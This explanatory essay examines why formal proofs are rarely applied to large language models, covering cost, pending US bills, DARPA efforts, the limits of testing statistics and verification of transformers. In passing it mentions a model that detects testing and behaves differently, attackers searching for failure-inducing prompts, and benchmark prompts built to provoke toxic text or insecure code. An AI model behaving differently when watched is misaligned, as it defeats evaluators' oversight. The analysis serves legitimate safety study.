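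Amazon Web Services rents out computing and storage, and a single mistake in a shared service can affect many customers. Rod Chapman, an engineer there, told ter Beek and colleagues that automated reasoning builds customers' trust because it establishes properties for all users, storage buckets and networks at once. ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, checks models of its machines' behaviour and generates code from them, with the stated aim of making the machines run reliably.

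Advocates of formal methods chose these examples, so the examples are weak evidence of how often proof is worth the money. But they suggest when companies will pay for it. The railway and aircraft companies could not sell their products without approval, and Intel, Amazon and ASML would have borne much of the cost of a failure themselves.

### Why machine learning is a hard market

Developers replace large language models within months, so a proof about one model could soon be out of date. Peter Neumann, who worked on an early attempt at a provably secure operating system in the 1970s, saw the same problem with ordinary software. He thought it unrealistic to prove everything about a system, because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the end of an evaluation. The problem is worse for neural networks. When the seL4 team added a feature, most of the old proof still held, but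 training can change every parameter of a network at once, so a proof about one set of parameters generally doesn't carry over to the next.

A proof that specialists write by hand is a very poor investment if developers replace the model it covers after a few months. An automatic verifier can be rerun after each change, which Potts and colleagues count as an advantage of formal verification because it shows immediately whether the change has broken a guarantee. A proof about the software around a model, such as the drone's gatekeeper, also remains valid when the developer replaces the model. Rapid replacement is therefore a good explanation for the lack of handmade proofs about models, but not for the lack of proofs about the software around them.

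Customers also cannot see how much assurance a product has. They can compare the price, speed and answers of two chatbots in an afternoon, but they cannot tell which is less likely to do something disastrous once in ten million conversations. A developer that spent heavily on reducing that risk would have to charge more for a product that looked the same. The Orange Book was meant to solve this by giving buyers a simple grade, but the highly rated products still sold badly.

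Many of the people a model could harm, including most victims of a pathogen designed with its help, are not the developer's customers. Even well-informed customers might not pay enough to protect everyone else, which is the usual argument for regulation.

### What the bills in Congress would require

No US law requires proof about an AI model, and the leading proposals would not require it either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

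| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

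The "verification" in the first two bills means examination by outsiders, not formal verification. As first introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act called for independent audits, incident reports and documents describing each model, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, welcomed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for a competitive market of independent verifiers.

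Campaigners for stricter rules have asked for much the same kind of evidence. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not ask for proof (ARI, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This should create plenty of work for people who test and audit models, but very little for people who prove theorems about them.

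The SAFE AI Act might indirectly create some demand for high assurance. Its regulator could set a standard that only very strong evidence would meet, for example for the software that confines a model during testing. Its liability rule would also make AI developers pay for some of the harm their models caused, which would put them in a position more like Intel's. A developer might respond by verifying its safeguards, but it could also run more tests, buy insurance or offer a less capable product. The bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

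The lack of a legal requirement for proof may result partly from the technical problem of defining what to prove. The Orange Book could require proof because Bell and LaPadula had already written a definition of security that a computer could check. A legislator who wanted proof that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon would have no such definition to cite.

### DARPA's attempt to start a market

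Since 2025, DARPA has been trying to build a market for formal methods in military software through an effort called Resilient Software Systems. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon official responsible for advanced computing and software, describes its two main parts. An Industry Accelerator funds selected companies to find out whether formal methods are commercially viable in their products. Pilot projects called Capstones, which run until 2028, apply the methods to high-priority systems and collect data on the results.

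The Senate Armed Services Committee has ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for getting DARPA's formal methods research into production. Shull attributes the slow uptake to a shortage of skilled people, the difficulty of fitting specialist tools into ordinary development, and the lack of a policy that rewards adoption. He also blames a "misconception" that formal methods are prohibitively expensive and slow.

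If Shull is right about the last point, companies' beliefs about cost have been a bigger obstacle than the cost itself, but his evidence is still thin. DARPA counts more than 20 successful transfers of its technology to military programmes, and a 2025 assessment of one purchase found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. But measuring costs and benefits is one of the strategy's main unfinished tasks.

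The strategy includes a draft five-level scale, which would let a buyer ask for more assurance in steps. At the first level, a contractor delivers an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The second level adds descriptions of all valid inputs, and the third adds a certificate that the software makes no memory errors. Proofs of particular properties come at the fourth level, and proofs of full correctness and security at the fifth. The scale could avoid one of the Orange Book's problems, because a programme could get something useful without paying for the top level. In May 2026, Shull was still asking industry how the government should describe such requirements in a contract and judge whether the work had succeeded.

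DARPA is also paying for tools that ordinary engineers can use. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, describe work at the aerospace company Collins under one such programme, PROVERS. One barrier to adoption they list is the lack of commercially licensed and supported tools, which is partly a result of the small market. The tools that do exist are poor, which keeps potential customers away and the market small.

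Potts and colleagues announced in 2014 that affordability was "no longer a barrier". More than a decade later, the Senate committee still had to ask for a plan to get formal methods into use. Lower cost alone did not lead to adoption, even in a department that faces attackers and has a very large budget.

### Companies that could afford many seL4s

The main objection to the economic explanation is that a shortage of money cannot have stopped the leading AI companies, which spend many billions of dollars on computing. At $440 per line, the correctness and security proofs for a kernel of seL4's size would cost about $3.8 million, so a billion dollars would pay for the proofs of more than 250 such kernels.

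A defender of the economic explanation can answer that a company may be able to afford proof and still have no reason to buy it. Digital could afford to finish the VAX security kernel but cancelled it because it expected the product to lose money. The same reasoning applies to a much richer company if neither its customers nor the law rewards the expense. Specialists also take time to train, however much a company can spend, and Shull reports that both government and industry are short of them.

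Another reply is that time was the scarce resource. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

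Six weeks is very little time for a conventional proof. The seL4 team estimated that a second kernel would take 8 person-years. Doing that work in six weeks would require about 70 people working in parallel without waiting for one another, which is unrealistic. The VAX security kernel took about eight years from conception to full field tests. If a company that publicly favours slowing down measures its delays in weeks, its competitors are unlikely to wait years for a proof.

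This reply is convincing where the proof has to be ready before the next model, but much less so for the software around the models, which a separate team could verify while training went ahead. The verified kernel seL4 has been open source since 2014, so a company that wanted one did not have to pay for the original proof. It would still have had to adapt its systems, which would have taken engineers away from work that customers were already paying for.

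## The view that the two communities accept different kinds of evidence

The cultural explanation for the limited uptake is that machine learning researchers trust measured performance, while assurance engineers trust arguments that cover every case. An AI company may leave a free verified kernel unused because adapting to it costs money, but also because its engineers have never felt a need for the kind of evidence a proof provides.

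Both standards made sense where they arose. An image classifier makes frequent, visible and mostly harmless mistakes, so a researcher can count them, make a change and count again the next day. An engineer who works on flight controls worries about a failure that may never occur during testing, so there may be nothing to count. In the most persuasive version of the cultural view, machine learning researchers had a standard that served them well, and they kept it when their systems took on work in which a rare failure could be disastrous. The habit then sustains itself, because a field that doesn't require proofs doesn't teach people to write them or reward those who do.

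### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester sees no failures at all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

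Aviation needs far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in civil airliners. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which they considered unreasonable. The limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

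By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines would need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target would run for 114 years, on average, before the first failure. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

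Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand hours will also be failure-free. Even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. The requirement is lower than three billion only because even odds are a weaker standard than 95% confidence. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

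The usual sources of that prior belief are weak. If a development method has produced an adequate system on each of ten projects, its chance of succeeding on the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini use, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past successes. Proof might be a better source. Littlewood and Strigini thought it could eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems. seL4 and CompCert have since come close to being examples.

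Engineers also hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that an input hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

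Safety engineers kept testing despite this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, while recognising that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. But the arithmetic explains why engineers came to rely on arguments about design.

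Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can show whether formal verification or voting works better at these failure rates, because the experiment would take as long as the testing. Engineers have to choose between them by extrapolation or reasoning. A machine learning researcher could therefore fairly object that the case for proof is untested where it is supposed to matter most.

### Testing a chatbot thirty million times

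The billion-hour problem is worst for systems that run continuously and can't be tested much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target falls from more than a million years to 1.32 years.

The same exception can apply to a chatbot. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a certain disastrous reply occurs in fewer than one in ten million conversations. Under the rule, the developer needs 30 million test conversations without such a reply. At a minute each, with 10,000 running at once, they would take 50 hours. Preferring measurement is therefore much better justified in machine learning than in aviation, at least for harms that arise within a single conversation.

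The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every conversation is judged correctly and that the test conversations resemble those in actual use. Judging 30 million conversations would require automatic judges, which make mistakes. If a judge wrongly raised an alarm in 0.3% of conversations, people would have 90,000 false alarms to sort through, and a judge that missed real failures would be worse. On the second assumption, Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another. An attacker deliberately creates a new environment by searching for requests that make the model fail. The test results would also be unrepresentative if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

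### What an average score leaves out

Machine learning researchers rarely report even a bound like 3/*n*. Their headline figure is usually the share of test questions a model answers correctly on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and their Google colleagues measured how much that figure hides. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

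Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right on 16 tries, four per question. The last column below shows the rate expected from the single-try score if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if tries were independent |
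|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models do better than they would if their errors were independent, because the errors cluster on certain questions. A model gets some questions wrong every time and most of the others right every time. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. The single-try score can't distinguish between these two kinds of question. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try but by 29.4 on sixteen, and the second comparison is much more informative for someone planning to let a model work unattended.

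Success on one question was also a poor predictor of success on closely related ones. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in total. Like Knight and Leveson's programs, the models tended to fail on the same inputs.

These figures make the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The figures therefore don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. People also made mistakes: individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions used to develop the final families.

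Even a flawless result would fall far short of the aviation standard. If a model answered correctly all 3,264 times, its error rate would be below about one in 1,100 by the 3/*n* rule. This bound is optimistic because six answers to the same question are not independent trials.

### The 1979 attack on program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about what should count as evidence long before large language models existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the idea that proof could make software trustworthy. Mathematicians publish some 200,000 theorems a year, by one estimate the paper cites, and many published proofs turn out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a written proof only starts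 the process that leads mathematicians to believe a theorem, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that proofs about programs can't go through the social process by which mathematicians check theorems, because nobody wants to read them. It describes a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would then have to believe the machine blindly or not at all. The program would also change soon afterwards, and the proof might not hold for the new version. The paper also argues that because a program's requirements start out as somebody's informal wishes, the step from those to a formal specification can never itself be formal.

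"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" wrongly predicted that nobody would verify a system big enough for real work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has since been verified, and people can believe the proof without reading it all because a machine checked it. The paper dismissed fully automatic verifiers as out of the question and gave little thought to people writing proofs for a machine to check. Its point about informal requirements has held up much better. The same point reappears in the Princeton textbook's warning that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, and in the IronFleet developers' dispute over what their guarantee meant.

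De Millo and colleagues also observed that programs are discontinuous, in that changing one character may wreck a program or make no difference. They took this as a reason to give up on proof, since a proof for one version might provide no evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini used the same observation against testing, because a program that succeeds on one input may fail on a similar one. The two groups largely agreed about what software is like but disagreed about what to do when no evidence is good enough.

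Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on verification, answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He has since credited it with some excellent observations, but complains that it compared sensible engineering without any verification to an unrealistic kind that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted, though he concedes that there were quite a few of them. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in another *Letter to the Editor* that he was grateful for the paper's explanation of why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs.

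Alex Groce, a software engineering researcher, thinks the paper probably contributed to a "proof winter" in funding. If so, beliefs about evidence clearly affected what got built, but he gives no funding figures. Pomerantz's letter is also anecdotal, and he seems to have welcomed a justification for what he was already doing.

### Hoare's question

Tony Hoare, who helped found the theory of program proof, told a conference of formal methods researchers in 1996 that the disasters they had predicted had not happened. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cites an analysis by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who attributed only about ten of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors. Most of the ten came from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and kept working through thousands of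 updates a year.

Hoare credits ordinary engineering discipline for the reliability of software. Managers made designers defend each stage of a project before experienced colleagues. The best teams treated a failed test as a sign of a flaw in how they worked, and fixed that flaw as well as the bug. Programmers also added checks they believed were unnecessary. In one kind of system, programs that looked for implausible records and reset them raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

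Debugging worked better than theory suggested. Hoare compares bugs to mosquitoes. A few bite at once, so programmers soon find and swat them, while a vast number hardly ever bite. If customers report 100 new errors a year, each of which would recur only once in 5,000 years, the program contains about half a million such errors. Users live with them comfortably because they use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, which exercise only a tiny part of what the code could do.

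Hoare's account explains well why unproved software rarely kills people by accident, but it is much less reassuring about attackers. It mostly concerns faults that users stumble on, while attackers look for faults that rarely appear in normal use. The HACMS red team, for example, took over an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Large language models also lack some of the protection that repetitive use gives, since people make all sorts of requests and can deliberately look for unusual ones.

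Hoare still thought the theory had been useful, because programmers had adopted structured code, type checking and the hiding of a component's internal details, all of which owed much to research on proof. He estimated that practice lagged about twenty years behind research and thought this healthy, because a company that adopts untested ideas takes on the risk that they fail. His answer suggests that the cultural divide reflects slow adoption more than refusal. The argument has continued, however. When a member of a safety engineers' mailing list pointed out in 2018 how much trusted software exists without formal assurance documents, Thomas (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures (Hoare)*, replied by citing Hoare's title.

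MacKenzie later told the history of these disputes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), presenting both sides' arguments and drawing on dozens of interviews with people from each, including Hoare and De Millo. Brian Hayes's review in American Scientist (2002) describes the book's central question as whether a proof is an exercise in formal logic or a social process by which people reach agreement. In a 2003 talk at Princeton University, MacKenzie spoke of several "cultures of proving", which clash with ordinary mathematics and are in tension with one another. Verification specialists have disagreed for decades about what a proof is, so the two communities do not divide simply into one that believes in proof and another that believes in tests.

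Hayes was unimpressed by the philosophical objections to software proofs. He thought proofs usually failed for practical reasons long before those objections mattered. In many languages, for example, the statement *x* = *y* + 1 may also change *y*, because both names can refer to the same place in memory, and a proof has to account for every such possibility. If he is right, programmers avoided proofs mainly for the technical and economic reason that they were laborious.

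### Separate fields with separate worries

Machine learning researchers and assurance engineers seldom have to meet. Verification researchers publish at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification, and machine learning researchers at NeurIPS or ICML, although VNN-COMP attracts some of both. Smaller choices about where to publish also reflect this separation. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on their 1993 paper, appeared in the newsletter of a club for people who work on safety-critical systems. Kelly and colleagues published their results as a live leaderboard on Kaggle, a website known for machine learning contests.

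Training also differs. Hoare remarked in 1996 that many or most working programmers had never studied formal methods, or even computing science, at university. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, who studied the community researching the safety of advanced AI, trace many of its founding ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the community together. Few of these activities would introduce a newcomer to aircraft certification.

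The two groups also worry about different risks. An assurance engineer typically worries that a component will fail and bring down a machine whose purpose everyone agrees on. People who work on the safety of large models often worry about a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal or does exactly what a malicious user asks. A failure rate per hour is a natural measure of the first risk but is awkward to apply to the second.

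Some critics who draw on safety engineering think AI safety has neglected useful lessons from it. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on assuring safety-critical systems before moving to AI, objects to equating safety with alignment to human intentions, since a system can do what people intended and still cause harm. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real incidents and argued that AI safety's vocabulary doesn't adequately account for the people and institutions around a model. Dobbe has separately urged the field to learn from system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system in its setting.

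The origin of *Humanity's First Exam* illustrates this view. The exam began with widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by new models, and one criterion for its questions was "shock value". A hazard analysis would have begun with ways the system could hurt someone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exam measures reliability and is not presented as covering the worst harms.

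### Trying things worked

Machine learning researchers have a strong counterargument, since their standard of evidence produced the systems people now want to make safe. De Millo and colleagues unintentionally supplied a precedent in the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm. Programmers used it for years before anyone could prove why it outperformed the original version in laboratory tests and everyday use. De Millo and colleagues also mention numerical programs that helped to build aircraft and drill oil wells although nobody knew why the programs worked, which could also be said of most neural networks.

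On this account, assurance engineers offered methods for systems that nobody in machine learning was building. Their methods required a specification and traceable code, and the most successful learned systems had neither. A researcher who had waited for assurance methods that worked on these systems would have contributed nothing to the field's progress.

Measuring reliability can also improve it without proof. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 tries right in 49.7% of the families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92.4%.

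Progress of this kind tends to require more and more testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a military-style command and control system, whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was about 70 times. The programmers had already fixed the faults that caused frequent failures, and each remaining fault took longer to find and improved reliability less when fixed. Trying things can take a model from 50% to 92%, but that is no reason to expect the same method to reach one failure in a billion.

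### What the cultural view predicts

The cultural view, unlike the economic view, predicts that machine learning researchers will pass up proofs of simple properties even when the proofs take little effort. This is hard to test because such proofs are rarely available. Nobody has offered these researchers an easy proof of an important property of a large language model, and the economic view already explains the lack of proofs about the software around such a model.

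The cultural view is more plausible for practices that need no specification and little money, such as hazard analysis and independent review. If these were also rare, the difficulty of specifying harm could not be the reason. The criticisms by Khlaaf, Raji and Dobbe suggest that the field was slow to adopt them, but these are experts' readings of papers and incidents. A count of how many developers carried out a hazard analysis, and when, would be much stronger evidence.

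Ordinary software is evidence against the cultural view. Programmers of payroll systems and telephone exchanges had different training from machine learning researchers, and many of their programs were far easier to specify, yet they too relied on testing and review. A preference for measured performance is therefore not peculiar to machine learning. The main exceptions to this reliance on testing and review were industries with demanding regulators or ruinously expensive mistakes, and incentives explain that pattern better than beliefs about evidence do.

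Machine learning's standards of evidence also seem to be changing in response to a new need, whereas a deeply rooted culture should be slow to change them. As single-try scores approached 100%, Kelly and colleagues, who work at one of the largest machine learning companies, proposed a measure on which one wrong answer can ruin the score. They still sample answers rather than construct proofs, but they share the assurance engineer's complaint that an average hides the failures that matter.

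Culture probably most affected which questions people thought to ask and whether they knew that another field had spent decades on them. Its effect on the absence of proofs is much harder to establish. A direct test would be to offer developers a finished proof for a component they already use, with no loss of speed and no extra work. If they turned it down, the reason could not be lost speed, extra work or the lack of a specification.

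## Whether proofs about networks can reach large language models

Nobody has been able to produce a useful proof about a whole large language model, so developers have had none to reject. If verification tools can't handle these models, that limit is enough to explain the lack of proofs about the models themselves, whatever a proof would cost and whatever researchers think of it. Otherwise, the reason would have to be cost or culture.

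### From 138 million parameters to a trillion

VGG-16, the largest network in the 2025 competition, has 138 million parameters. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, which according to The Next Web has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues sum up the problem in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025) as "Verified Models Are Not Real Models".

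The survey *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) similarly lists large language models as a subject for future work, although its search terms included "Large Language Model" and "Transformer". Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and kept 46 of 916 papers. The four libraries don't carry the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so the survey probably missed some relevant research.

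The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. For images, bound propagation can cover infinitely many inputs at once by allowing each pixel value to vary within a small range, which produces pictures that look alike. Prompts are harder to group this way because two prompts with the same meaning may have no words in common, and changing one word can reverse a prompt's meaning.

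Part of the difficulty must come from how language models work and what people want to prove about them, because parameter counts don't explain all of it either. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Yet Ladner and Althoff (2026), who ran most of their experiments in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* on GPT-2, report that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

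### Why attention is hard to bound

Language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which let the model combine information from different tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of values *v* taken from the tokens it can read:

*y* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1. Each depends on a score, which the head computes by multiplying numbers from the current token (the query) by numbers from the token it attends to (the key). When the prompt varies, the queries, keys and values can all vary at once.

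Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose values are both 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that treats the weights separately can prove only that the output lies between 8 and 12. Real tools do better, but the range they compute is usually still wider than the true one, and the next block starts from that wider range. If each block doubled the excess width, GPT-2's 12 blocks would multiply it by 4,096, and 60 blocks by more than 10¹⁸.

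Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. When the query varies, finding a head's worst case over boxes of inputs is NP-hard even with two tokens. When the query is fixed, an efficient method finds the exact answer. Ataei also developed a method that bounds the weights and values together. On all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, its bounds were tighter than those of standard bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each result covers only one head, and nobody has yet combined them into a proof about the whole model.

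### Transformers in the competition

The designers had to simplify the networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues describe two networks, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, that split a small image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. One has two layers and 4 patches, and the other has three layers and 16 patches.

The designers also replaced the usual normalisation step. In most transformers, this step divides each token's numbers by a measure of their spread. The divisor therefore changes with the input, and a verifier has to bound the result of the division. The replacement uses a divisor fixed during training, which makes the step multiplication by a constant.

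The two networks label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The property to prove is that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1 step out of 255.

The safeNLP benchmark has two text datasets. One consists of ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human, which EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers intended to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The network to be verified uses these numbers to sort the sentence into one of two classes. It has one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters.

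For each sentence, the designers generated variants by altering letters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. They then took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. A tool must prove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

### Why a box is a poor stand-in for a meaning

If embeddings had only two numbers, "Are you a robot?" might be at (1, 1) and "Am I talking to a machine?" at (3, 3). The smallest box around them would also contain the corner (1, 3), which is not close to either. The embedding of "Do you sell robots?" might lie there, or there might be no sentence there. In 30 dimensions a box has more than a billion corners, and a few dozen variants cannot come near most of them. A counterexample that a tool finds near an empty corner may not correspond to anything a person could type.

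The box can also be too small. A paraphrase the designers didn't generate may lie outside it, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier and may put a sentence in the wrong place. A verified classifier could still be useful as a filter in front of a chatbot, but the guarantee would apply to lists of 30 numbers rather than to the sentences themselves.

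Listing the permitted substitutions would avoid the empty corners, since every item on the list would be real text. But a 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions. Ataei's method can find the exact worst case over such a list efficiently, though again only for a single head. Ladner and Althoff instead enclose the embeddings of each word's dictionary synonyms in a shape that fits them more tightly than a box, but it still contains points between the synonyms that are not the embedding of any word.

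### Guarantees with a probability attached

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to work with larger models. NNV, one of the competition's tools, has an option based on conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this method runs a network on *n* sampled inputs and records the largest error. The probability that the next input from the same source produces a larger error is at most 1/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 inputs is equally likely to produce the largest. With 999 samples, that is one in a thousand. The size of the network hardly matters, but the guarantee no longer covers every input. In particular, it does not cover prompts chosen by an attacker, since these are not random draws from the source the developer sampled.

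Randomized smoothing does protect against an attacker, within a limited distance. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and at least a fraction *p* of all noisy copies would get that label, the answer cannot change within a distance of:

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction *p* of the area to its left. Suppose 300 noisy copies all get the same label. By the 3/*n* rule, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, *r* is then about 1.16. For a small picture with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, that is like changing every value by about 5 steps out of 255. But the guarantee applies to the slower, noisier classifier that takes the vote, which is often less accurate than the original network. Text also has no obvious equivalent of slight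 noise. Researchers can delete or replace random words, but the guarantee then covers only a limited number of changed words, and people can rephrase a whole request.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) obtained bounds without sampling error for models of up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times the size of VGG-16, by considering one prompt at a time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely each complete response is. BEAVER explores the most likely responses first and automatically checks each one it completes. If responses that pass have a total probability of 0.55, responses that fail have 0.15, and unfinished responses have 0.30, the chance of a response that passes is between 0.55 and 0.85, depending on how many of the unfinished ones would pass and how likely those are.

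The researchers called a prompt risky if they could prove this chance was below 0.9, and safe if they could prove it was at least 0.9. The table gives the results for 300 prompts per task. The prompts combine difficult requests with instructions designed to provoke bad answers, so the figures do not describe everyday use.

| Model | Parameters | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
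|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Model size is not much of an obstacle because BEAVER only has to run the model. Response length is a serious obstacle because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with it, and the researchers limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. The bounds also depend on the automatic check. For toxic text, the check is another neural network, so a toxic response counts as harmless if that network misjudges it. Most importantly, a result for one prompt guarantees nothing about any other prompt.

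### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also change a network to make it easier to verify, for example by limiting how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. Suppose that moving the input by a distance *d* changes the gap between the network's top two scores by at most *L* × *d*. The label then stays the same within a distance ε if the gap at the original input is greater than *L* × ε. With *L* = 2 and ε = 0.3, a gap of 0.9 is enough, because the gap can shrink by at most 0.6.

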